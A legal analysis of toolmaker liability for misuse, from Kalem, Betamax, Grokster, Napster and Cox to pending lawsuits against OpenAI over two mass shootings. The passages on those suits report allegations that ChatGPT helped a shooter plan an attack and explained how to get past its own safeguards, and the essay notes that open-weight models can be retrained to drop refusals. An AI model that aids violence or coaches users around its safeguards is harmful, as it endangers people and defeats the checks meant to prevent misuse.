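# What past fights over liability for dual-use tools imply for general-purpose AI models

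## How a toolmaker can be liable for what users do

A dual-use tool is a product, service or piece of information that has substantial lawful uses but that people can also use to do harm. Examples include encryption software, file-sharing programs, design files for printable guns, online platforms and the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Victims and governments often pursue the developer as well as the user who did the harm, since the user may be anonymous, bankrupt or dead. American law has several rules for deciding when the developer is liable for what the user did, and most of them took shape in disputes over earlier tools.

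In 2019 a federal jury in Virginia found that Cox Communications, an internet provider, had wilfully enabled its subscribers to copy more than 10,000 works, and awarded music companies $1 billion, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed what was left of the finding against Cox, because the company had not intended its subscribers to infringe.

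OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now faces suits over two mass shootings. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". The claimants allege that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, but the company's leaders overruled the team and closed the account instead. OpenAI denies that the executive the claimants blame took part in that decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police. The other suits concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims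 ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that one survivor has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

Illegal downloads and school shootings are very different harms, but both raise the legal question of when the maker of a tool with ordinary lawful uses is liable for what a user chose to do with it.

### Four routes to the toolmaker

Suppose a hardware shop sells a crowbar to a customer, who uses it to force open the door of a house. The householder wants the shop to pay.

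One option for a burgled householder is to sue the shop that sold the burglar's crowbar for its own negligence. The householder must prove that the shop owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for the safety of certain people), that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. The claim fails on an ordinary sale, because a reasonable shopkeeper does not question everyone who buys a crowbar. It could succeed if the customer tells the shopkeeper which house he means to break into, because a person who gives a dangerous thing to someone she knows, or has reason to know, is likely to hurt others with it can be liable for the resulting harm. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment, and it does not require the shopkeeper to want the burglary to happen.

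The position changes again if the shopkeeper learns of the plan only after the sale. American courts generally recognise no duty to warn strangers about a crime that someone else is planning. They make exceptions for certain relationships, most famously when a psychotherapist's patient threatens an identifiable person. Much therefore depends on whether a court sees the defendant as having supplied something dangerous or as having merely stayed silent. OpenAI takes the second view in one of the Florida cases, arguing that it had no means of knowing about the planned attack and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for Tumbler Ridge claimants, emphasises what the chatbot supplied, and distinguishes a chatbot that helps to plan murders from a search engine that someone asks where to buy a gun.

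Causation has two parts. The householder must show that the burglary would not have happened if the shop had acted with reasonable care, and the shop may reply that the burglar could have bought an identical crowbar next door. The householder must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm is connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct for the law to attribute it to the defendant. A break-in at the house the customer named is very closely connected to the sale. If the burglar drops a cigarette and burns down the street, the shop has a much better argument that the damage is too remote.

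Negligence is mostly state law, and the duties differ from place to place, so the choice of court can matter a great deal. OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts should decide them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

Under product liability, the claimant must instead prove that a product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the injury. In most states, a claimant who can show a manufacturing flaw, such as bad steel that makes a crowbar shatter in use, does not have to prove carelessness. A design defect is harder to establish. The claimant often has to identify a safer, feasible design that the maker did not adopt, and the court weighs the added expense and lost usefulness of that design against the harm it would have prevented.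 The householder's design claim would fail because a crowbar that can free a jammed window can also force a locked one, and no redesign would change that. A design claim over a chatbot is more arguable, since a developer can train a model to answer some requests and refuse others. The claimant must still persuade the court that a chatbot is a "product", because product law developed around physical goods and courts have disagreed over how far it extends to software.

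British Columbia's government relies on both theories in its own suit over Tumbler Ridge. It accuses OpenAI of designing an unsafe product and of acting negligently, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Negligence and product claims concern the toolmaker's own failings. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, so the claimant has to prove both the user's wrong and the toolmaker's connection to it. Aiding and abetting requires that the defendant knowingly and substantially helped, with the aim that the wrong succeed. An example is a shopkeeper who grinds a crowbar to fit a particular door in return for a share of what the burglar steals. Copyright law has its own forms of secondary liability. Contributory infringement means intentionally bringing about another's infringement. Vicarious liability falls on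 someone who can control the infringing activity and profits directly from it, even without knowing about it. Vicarious liability does not fit the crowbar example well, because the shop has no control over the tool after the sale.

The state can enforce criminal and regulatory law without a victim who sues. A prosecutor must prove each element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Helping with a crime is generally a crime only if the helper meant the crime to happen, but legislatures can set a lower threshold. California's statute on burglary tools, which lists the crowbar by name, makes it a misdemeanour to make or alter an instrument while having reason to believe that someone intends to use it in a crime. Legislatures can also ban a tool or require a licence to sell, export or publish it. The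 government then has to show that the maker broke the rule and, for a conviction, usually that the maker did so knowingly, but it need not show that anyone was harmed. If a city required shops to check the identification of everyone who buys a crowbar, a shop that skipped the check would be in breach even if no customer misused one.

### Knowing and intending

Much of the law in this area depends on the toolmaker's state of mind, and "knowing" covers several different things. A shopkeeper who sells crowbars knows that some of them will be used in burglaries. Knowing that a particular customer will burgle a particular house tonight is far more specific. If she strongly suspects this and deliberately avoids reading a note that might confirm it, she is wilfully blind, which courts commonly treat as equivalent to knowledge. She doesn't necessarily intend a burglary in any of these cases, since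 she may disapprove of it and simply want the sale. Intention is easier to infer if she advertises the crowbar as a quick, quiet way to open any back door.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in the Cox case, a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe (Mann, *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*). A claimant can prove that intent in only two ways, by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. Knowing that some subscribers will infringe is not enough.

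If proven, the Tumbler Ridge complaints would show that OpenAI knew a great deal, but not that anyone there wanted a shooting. Under the rule in Cox, the claims would fail for lack of that intent, but Cox is a copyright decision and does not govern negligence or product claims under state law. Mann expects the decision to come up in future disputes over AI systems that go astray, though how much weight it will carry is uncertain. British Columbia's theories of negligence and unsafe design do not require proof that OpenAI intended the harm.

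Knowledge can be hard to prove. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, considered a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to recruit. He expected claimants to struggle to show that the developer knew of that particular use, as claimants had in an earlier Supreme Court case against Twitter and other platforms over attacks by the Islamic State. He made that prediction before the shooting suits. Claimants are in a much better position than in Henderson's example when the developer's own system has flagged an account and its own staff have read it.

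### What can stop a claim

A claimant with a good case on one of these routes can still lose because of statutory immunity, free-speech protection, or the argument that the user's crime broke the chain of causation.

An immunity is a statutory bar on certain claims, whatever their merits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Since 2005, gun makers and dealers have had immunity, with exceptions, from suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Hardware shops have no such immunity. AI developers may not have it either, since a chatbot composes its own sentences. Henderson notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that Section 230 probably does not cover generative AI. A system that pieces together extracts from other people's text, as a search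 engine does, would have a more plausible claim to immunity. Henderson also points out that the more a developer shapes a model's output to its own preferences, including for safety, the weaker its claim to immunity.

The First Amendment limits damages for speech as well as outright bans, because a court that orders someone to pay for speaking is exercising state power. A pamphlet on how to open a door with a crowbar is speech, unlike the sale of the crowbar itself, and its author has substantial protection even if burglars can use the instructions. Incitement to imminent lawless action and speech integral to a crime are among the exceptions. Henderson and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argue that a chatbot's text is probably protected too, partly because developers may express themselves through a model and partly because users have a right to receive information. A woman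 suing OpenAI over her husband's death in the Florida State University shooting has told the court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The remaining barrier is proximate cause. Courts once readily held that a third person's deliberate crime broke the causal link between an earlier careless act and the harm. They are now more willing to keep the link if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the earlier act was careless because it risked that very crime. The shopkeeper who sold to the man with the announced plan therefore cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the buyer for the burglary. Henderson suggests that an AI developer might have a stronger defense if the user got past the model's safeguards with elaborate prompts or by retraining it. That defense is weaker if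 the model explained how to get past them. *Mother Jones* magazine has reported that ChatGPT did this for the Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### Four earlier fights

Disputes over four kinds of tool supply most of the precedents.

- **Encryption.** Until the late 1990s the United States controlled the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Cryptographers challenged the licensing rules as restraints on speech, and prosecutors investigated the author of one popular program without ever charging him.
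- **File-sharing.** Record labels and film studios sued the companies behind Napster, Grokster and similar services over their users' copying, and later sued internet providers such as Cox.
- **Printable guns.** In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take its files for a plastic pistol off the internet, on the ground that posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. Several states later passed restrictions of their own.
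- **Online platforms.** People injured by what users posted sued the websites that carried it. Congress responded with Section 230, and courts have been working out its limits ever since.

The file-sharing and platform cases were mostly private suits for damages or an order to stop. The disputes over encryption and printable guns were mostly about whether the state could ban a tool or require a licence for it, and nobody had to prove that a user had hurt anyone. A result in one kind of dispute does not automatically apply to the other. A court that strikes down a licensing rule for encryption code decides that the government may not restrain publication in that way, but leaves open whether a person harmed with the code could sue its author. Similarly, Cox's victory over the record labels does not prevent Congress from placing new duties on internet providers.

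### Hosted and open-weight models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, correcting a computer program or explaining a chemical reaction. Its abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. As with the crowbar, the same ability often serves good and bad ends, so an explanation that helps a chemistry student may also help a poisoner.

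How a developer releases a model determines what it can do about misuse afterwards. A hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner. The company running the service can keep records, screen requests, close accounts and change the model quickly. These controls don't always work. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but she opened another.

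An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The developer can choose the training data, test the model and decide whether to release it, but after release it cannot recall the copies or see what people ask them. A user with modest technical skill can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

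An open-weight developer, much like a hardware shop, cannot see how its tool is used after handing it over. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use and cut off access, so it has more means of preventing harm, and a claimant has more evidence of what it knew. The Tumbler Ridge complaints centre on the shooter's flagged account, which the developer could not have noticed if the shooter had been running a downloaded model at home. Some cases fall in between, because any company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. That company, rather than the original developer, then holds the records and can close the account.

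## File-sharing and the rule that the maker must intend the misuse

Cox Communications avoided liability for its subscribers' copying under the rule that a company must have intended the misuse. That rule came from three earlier disputes, over a silent film, a video recorder and a pair of file-sharing programs.

### A silent film and a video recorder

The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), starts the history with Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers, the 1911 case in which the Supreme Court first found contributory infringement. Without permission from the copyright owner, Harper & Brothers, the Kalem Company had a writer read Lew Wallace's novel *Ben-Hur* and describe parts of it, then filmed actors performing the scenes. Kalem sold the film to distributors, and theatres charged the public to see it. The appeals court held that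 the film infringed the book only when a theatre showed it, because the showing amounted to an unlicensed dramatic performance. The theatres were therefore the direct infringers, and Harper had to show why Kalem should be liable for what they did.

Kalem argued that its film had innocent uses, such as a private showing at home. The appeals court replied that Harper therefore had to prove that Kalem promoted the guilty use, which Harper could easily do because Kalem had advertised the film to theatre owners. The Supreme Court agreed. It contrasted Kalem with an indifferent liquor merchant, who does not become an accomplice merely by supposing, or even knowing, that a buyer means to use the liquor unlawfully. Kalem had sought the infringing use and made the film chiefly for it.

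Lower courts later adopted a broader test. In 1971 an appeals court in New York held that a person is liable if he or she knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. The words "materially contributes" made many later claims possible, because a company can contribute to infringement without wanting it to happen.

The next Supreme Court case concerned Sony's Betamax, the first video recorder for home use. Universal and Disney sued because viewers were using it to copy television programmes, and argued that Sony should pay for supplying the recorder. The justices at first voted five to four for the studios. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had second thoughts, the Court heard the case again, and in January 1984 Sony won by five to four. The country had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and shops had sold about 10 million by the time the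 case reached the Supreme Court.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion, borrowed a rule from patent law. A patent owner can sue a company that knowingly sells a part specially made for infringing the patent, but cannot sue over an ordinary commodity with a substantial lawful use. Otherwise the owner of one patent could control trade in goods that have little to do with the invention. Stevens saw the same danger in copyright. He worded his test in three slightly different ways, and the most generous requires only that the product be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". A maker can meet that standard even if many of its customers use the product to infringe.

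The Court gave two reasons why people could lawfully use the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later. First, some copyright owners didn't object. Representatives of the four major sports leagues testified to this, as did Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter, who liked the idea of families watching his show together when everyone was home. Second, the Court held that recording for later viewing was fair use even when the copyright owner objected.

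### Grokster and the evidence of intent

File-sharing companies tried to put themselves in Sony's position. Napster kept a central index of its users' music, and it shut down after the courts ordered it to block infringing files. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, gave out software that worked without a central index. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one user's computer to the next. Once people had installed the software, neither company could control what they did with it. An appeals court ruled for the companies because the software was capable of substantial lawful uses, even though people mostly used it to infringe.

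The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2005 and reinterpreted the Betamax decision as a rule about proving intent. A court may not presume that a company wants infringement merely because it sells a product with substantial lawful uses and knows that some buyers misuse it, but the court may consider other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The claimant must prove that object from the company's clear statements or other active steps. Lawyers call this conduct inducement, and the standard example is an advertisement that urges people to infringe.

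Ochoa lists three kinds of evidence that persuaded the Court:

- Both companies courted former Napster users, whose appetite for infringing copies was well known.
- Neither company tried to develop filters or any other way of reducing infringement.
- Both companies earned money from advertisements that the software displayed to active users, so their income rose as people used it more.

The Court gave limited weight to the missing filters. It warned in footnote 12 of its opinion that failing to prevent infringement cannot by itself establish liability if the product has substantial lawful uses. A different answer would have been hard to reconcile with the Betamax decision, which Sony won even though its recorders had nothing to stop people copying films. A company's failure to filter can therefore strengthen a claimant's case only when there are other signs of intent.

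Many lower courts still treated knowledge as enough in some circumstances. In 2007 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available there, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and kept providing access anyway. A company that received a precise complaint therefore had good reason to act on it. The record labels sued Cox on a similar theory.

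### Cox v. Sony

Sony, the toolmaker in the 1984 case, was now on the copyright owners' side, because its music company was one of the labels. In 2013 and 2014 the labels' agent, MarkMonitor, looked for people offering songs through BitTorrent, a system for passing files directly between users. It noted their IP addresses, which Cox could match to accounts, and sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*. Cox had about six million subscribers, and its contract forbade them to use their connections this way.

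Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests to stop and ended with the loss of the account. Over the two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, or about one for every 5,100 notices, though a single account could attract many notices. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

Federal law gives internet providers a safe harbour from copyright claims only if they have a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances and carry it out. In 2018, an appeals court held in another music company's case that Cox did not qualify. Cox therefore had to fight the labels' claim on its merits, and lost. The jury awarded $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

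The appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It accepted that failing to prevent infringement is not enough without other evidence of intent, but Ochoa explains that it thought the labels had such evidence. Cox knew of specific cases of repeat infringement and had traced them to particular accounts. It believed those customers would infringe again, but it kept serving them because it did not want to lose the revenue. Sony never had such specific knowledge about the people who bought its recorders.

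On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that its service is "tailored to infringement". A provider induces infringement if it actively encourages it through specific acts, as Grokster did. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, which means it fails the Betamax test. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that both grounds have counterparts in the patent statute.

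The labels could not use either route on these facts. They had no evidence that Cox had promoted infringement, and Cox had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and some terminations. Internet access also has many lawful uses. Thomas cited the liquor merchant from Kalem and footnote 12 from Grokster to support the point that mere knowledge and a failure to act do not amount to intent.

Thomas limited liability to two routes because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He reasoned that Congress normally writes that kind of liability into the statute when it wants it. The Court had recognised a few forms of it before the Act, and the majority would not add to them. That ended the "material contribution" theory, which lower courts had used for more than 50 years. The labels argued that the safe harbour would make no sense unless Congress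 had assumed providers could be liable in cases like this one. Thomas answered that the safe harbour only creates extra protections, and that under the statute, failing to qualify does not count against a provider.

The majority's reasoning is thin for a decision of this importance. For the "tailored" route, it relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in Grokster. Ochoa notes that she wrote for only three justices, never used the word "tailored", and did not suggest that these were the only two ways to prove liability. The majority also did not engage with the decades of lower-court decisions it was overturning. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case*, similarly complains that the majority announced its rule without giving reasons that might persuade a doubter. Lower courts have to follow the rule in copyright cases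 regardless, so the lack of reasons matters more when a judge in another field is deciding whether to adopt it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting secondary liability to two routes. In her view, the earlier cases had not ruled out other kinds that courts had long recognised, including aiding and abetting, which the Court discussed in a 2023 case against Twitter. She would let a court infer the intent required for aiding and abetting when a defendant goes ahead knowing that the wrong is substantially certain to follow.

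The labels could not meet even that standard, because Cox knew which connections had been used to infringe but not who had used them. Sotomayor gave the example of a family home that had received three notices. Cox might know that someone there was substantially certain to infringe again, but not which family member it would be, or whether it would be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less about who was using the connections it sold to university housing, hospitals, military bases and smaller providers with thousands of customers of their own.

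She warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because an internet provider with no realistic risk of liability has little reason to meet the conditions for protection. The warning is persuasive for companies that supply internet access, but weaker for companies that store users' files, which may still face claims of direct or vicarious infringement. Those claims do not require proof of intent, and Ochoa expects such companies to keep removing material when copyright owners complain, to stay within the safe harbour.

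### Selling a product and running a service

The majority opinion applies the rule for Sony's recorders to a service. Ochoa objects that Sony had nothing more to do with its customers after the sale, and that it knew some of them would infringe but could not find out which. An internet provider, by contrast, deals with its subscribers every day. If it later learns that a customer is infringing, it has to decide whether to keep supplying the service.

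The earlier Supreme Court cases do not answer this objection, because they were about products that the maker could not control after distributing them. Kalem sold reels of film, Sony sold machines, and Grokster and StreamCast gave out software, although they kept sending advertisements to its users. The Court was considering companies of that kind when it wrote in footnote 12 that failing to prevent infringement is not enough for liability. The majority opinion describes Cox as "merely providing a service to the general public". That description fits Cox's millions of ordinary subscribers better than the accounts that it had already traced and decided to keep.

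Better arguments for the result in Cox's own case include Sotomayor's point about shared connections and the harm of cutting people off. A household that loses its internet access loses far more than the ability to copy music, and Ochoa himself regards that as a disproportionate penalty. Neither argument applies well to a hosted AI model. A developer can see what the user typed and how the model replied. Most personal accounts probably have one regular user, and someone who loses a chatbot account can still reach a bank or a doctor online. Those differences could decide a case under Sotomayor's approach, but they would matter little under the majority's rule, because a company can know exactly what a user is doing and still not intend it.

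A year before the Cox decision, a federal judge had accepted the distinction between products and services in a case about ChatGPT. The New York Times and other newspapers claimed that people were using ChatGPT to reproduce their articles, and that OpenAI was liable for contributing to the infringement. OpenAI pointed to the chatbot's many lawful uses. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the claim proceed, partly because OpenAI had a continuing relationship with its users, according to Best of AI's *Judge calls out OpenAI's "straw man" argument* (2025). The Times had attached more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing outputs to its complaint, and Stein gave weight to these and to public reports of the problem, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). In December he refused to dismiss a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis. He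 applied a standard that required only that OpenAI knew or should have known what users were doing. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned that this standard might no longer hold after the Supreme Court decided Cox.

### What courts have done with Cox

The clearest effect of Cox so far has been on another internet provider, Grande Communications of Texas. In 2022 a jury found Grande liable for wilfully infringing 1,403 recordings and awarded $47 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, Supreme Court wipes out Grande Communications' $47M music piracy*. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages in 2024 but upheld the finding of liability, reasoning that Grande knew about the infringement and had not taken basic measures against it. On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals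 court to reconsider in light of Cox.

In its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026), Grande Communications asks the appeals court to end the case in its favour. Its strongest point is that the labels' lawyer told the jury at trial that the labels did not need to prove Grande had encouraged anyone to infringe. The brief is one side's argument, but the labels' theory was so close to the one that failed against Cox that it is hard to see how the verdict could stand.

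District courts have been more willing to let claims proceed. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California decided *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, in which a photographer alleged that Twitter had done nothing after he sent it more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures. The judge let the claim go forward, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored specific complaints. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) tentatively concludes from the ruling that *Cox* does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringement.

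The ruling looks vulnerable. The Supreme Court mentioned Cox's warnings as evidence that the company had not encouraged infringement, but did not make warnings a condition of escaping liability. Grande Communications makes this argument in its brief, saying that a defendant does not have to prove it discouraged anyone. If ignoring notices counts as encouragement, courts would in effect be applying the knowledge standard that the Court rejected. The judge was also deciding only whether the photographer's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

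A ruling against the chipmaker NVIDIA is easier to reconcile with Cox. NVIDIA distributes a toolkit called the NeMo Megatron Framework, which other companies use to build and train language models. Three authors allege that the toolkit included scripts, or short programs, for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included more than 197,000 books taken from a pirate library. In an April 2026 brief, NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was general-purpose and that the authors had pointed to no advertising or other act that encouraged infringement.

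On 5 May Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim proceed. He considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit and noted the authors' allegation that they served only to speed up infringement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* reports that this distinguished them from Sony's recorders and Cox's internet service. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses vicarious liability claim but allows all others by Nazemian* (2026) adds that he also found the allegations of inducement sufficient.

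Much depends on whether a court examines the whole product or a single feature, because almost any general-purpose system has substantial lawful uses as a whole, but one of its features may not. NVIDIA may still win on the facts. The pirated books were only part of The Pile, so NVIDIA could try to show that customers had lawful reasons to download the rest. The authors still have to prove that the dataset contained their books.

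Claims over what people do with chatbots have been less successful. After Cox, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reject the newspapers' contributory claims because they rested on knowledge rather than intent. The Times dropped its claim against OpenAI rather than defend it, and the music publisher Concord had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August Stein dismissed the newspapers' material-contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft and barred them from refiling, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Because the newspapers had conceded the point, he did not have to decide whether a chatbot developer could ever intend its users' infringement.

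The Times also tried to add a new claim designed to satisfy Cox, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models on copyrighted work. The claim would have tested how far "tailored to infringement" extends, but Stein refused to allow it because the newspapers had not justified raising it so late (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*).

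Disney and other film studios are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, over pictures of their characters, and the case may produce a contested ruling. In July 2026 Midjourney asked a court in Los Angeles to reject the studios' contributory claim, arguing that there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that Cox still permits claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that another judge in the same federal district had already allowed direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, the Chinese developer of Hailuo AI, which the studios say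 produces near-perfect likenesses of their characters.

Some claims against AI companies concern the company's own copying and have little to do with misuse by customers. MLex reported that on the day of the Cox decision, a judge in California let a group of authors add a contributory claim against Meta. They say Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent. Publishers who lose a contributory claim over users' prompts can still sue a developer directly for copying their work to train a model, without having to prove intent.

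Copyright owners are now likely to look harder for evidence of inducement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that the new standard will be hard to meet against most general-purpose technologies, but adds that product design, marketing and internal messages can still show that a company encouraged infringement. A developer's private emails about why it left out a filter could therefore be stronger evidence of inducement than the missing filter itself.

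### Beyond copyright

Cox interprets copyright law, so it does not bind a court deciding whether an AI developer must pay for a death or injury. Its reasoning does not transfer easily either. The majority relied on the Copyright Act's silence and on copyright's historical ties to patent law, whereas judges developed much of negligence and product liability law without waiting for a legislature to authorise each kind of claim.

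Cox may not even extend to trademarks. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a product to someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The Court rejected a very similar theory in Cox, and "reason to know" suggests a standard closer to carelessness than intent. The Cox majority did not mention the 1982 case. Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will invoke Cox anyway and that appeals courts will disagree about whether it applies.

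AI developers can still cite Cox in injury cases as sound policy, arguing that a company should not have to pay for every misuse of a general-purpose tool, especially if it could avoid paying only by ceasing to serve large numbers of people. That concern is real, but the Betamax rule addressed a narrower one, that copyright owners might gain control over machines and trades that had little to do with their works. Bereaved families who ask a developer to take reasonable precautions are not seeking that kind of control.

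If a court adopted the intent rule for injuries, a general-purpose model would easily pass the test of substantial lawful uses, so the claimant would have to prove that the maker encouraged the misuse. There would rarely be such proof against the maker of an ordinary chatbot. But a company that removed the refusals from an open-weight model and advertised the result to fraudsters would be in much the same position as Grokster.

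## File-sharing and the rule that control brings responsibility

The intent rule that protected Cox applies only to contributory infringement. The jury had also found the company vicariously liable, a finding that requires neither intent nor knowledge. An appeals court reversed that finding in 2024 because the record labels could not show that Cox made money from the infringement itself.

### Dance halls and landlords

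A company is vicariously liable for copyright infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the people who infringe and profits directly from the infringement. Judges developed this rule from an older one that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Ignorance is no defence, because if it were, companies would have a good reason not to look for wrongdoing.

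In the leading case, decided in 1963 and recounted in the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), a department store let another business sell records on its premises and took a percentage of every sale. Some of the records were bootlegs, and the store was liable because it could supervise the seller and earned money from each bootleg sold. The judges in that case contrasted the owner of a dance hall with a landlord, who is not liable for his tenants' infringement if he charges a fixed rent and does not supervise them. The dance hall owner is liable when a band plays songs without permission, because he can control what happens there and the band brings in paying customers.

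Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, gave a practical reason for holding the dance hall liable. A songwriter may be unable to find the band or collect money from it, but the hall can fairly easily prevent or limit the infringement. Posner also noted that vicarious liability normally applies to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee, and that copyright courts had extended it to similar relationships. A chatbot's users are not its developer's agents, so a family suing over a shooting could not simply rely on copyright's version of vicarious liability.

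Courts later relaxed the profit requirement. In 1996 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard a case about a flea market whose vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission, but it collected admission and parking fees. The court held that these fees met the requirement because the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for customers.

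### Napster's index

Shawn Fanning was a 19-year-old college student when he devised Napster, according to Greene, in *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law*. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) explains how it worked:

1. A new user installed Napster's free program, registered a name and password, and put music files in a folder to share.
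2. Whenever the user logged in, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers. The servers added them to an index of everything available at that moment.
3. Another user typed in a song or an artist. A server looked for those words among the file names and sent back a list of matches.
4. When that person chose a file, the server supplied the internet address of the computer holding it, and the two computers made the copy directly.

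Napster's servers did not store the music, but users needed them to find songs. Up to 87 per cent of the files may have been under copyright. The record labels' trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and the songs were still available after Napster said it had removed the users who offered them. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had written that Napster needed to remain ignorant of users' real names and addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music". The Ninth Circuit held that Napster knew of specific infringing material and had failed to remove it, which was probably enough for contributory infringement under the law at the time.

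The index also gave Napster control. The company could search it for song titles, as users did, and its terms allowed it to close any account for any reason. Napster's servers did not read the contents of the files, so the court limited the company's duty to policing the index and the accounts. On the profit requirement, the judges noted that Napster's future revenue depended on how many users it had, and that more music attracted more users.

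The Ninth Circuit also held that the Betamax rule is no defence to vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court was not considering such a claim in 1984. Posner read the same decision as clearing Sony of vicarious infringement too. If the Ninth Circuit is right, a general-purpose tool's many lawful uses do not protect a company that controls and profits from infringement.

Judge Marilyn Patel's first injunction, in July 2000, made Napster responsible for keeping all of the labels' music off the system. In *A&M Records v. Napster*, the appeals court thought this went too far. It ruled that the labels had to identify their songs and the files containing them, and that Napster then had to block those files and police its system as far as the design allowed. The court refused to let Napster pay a royalty instead, because that would have forced the labels to do business with Napster.

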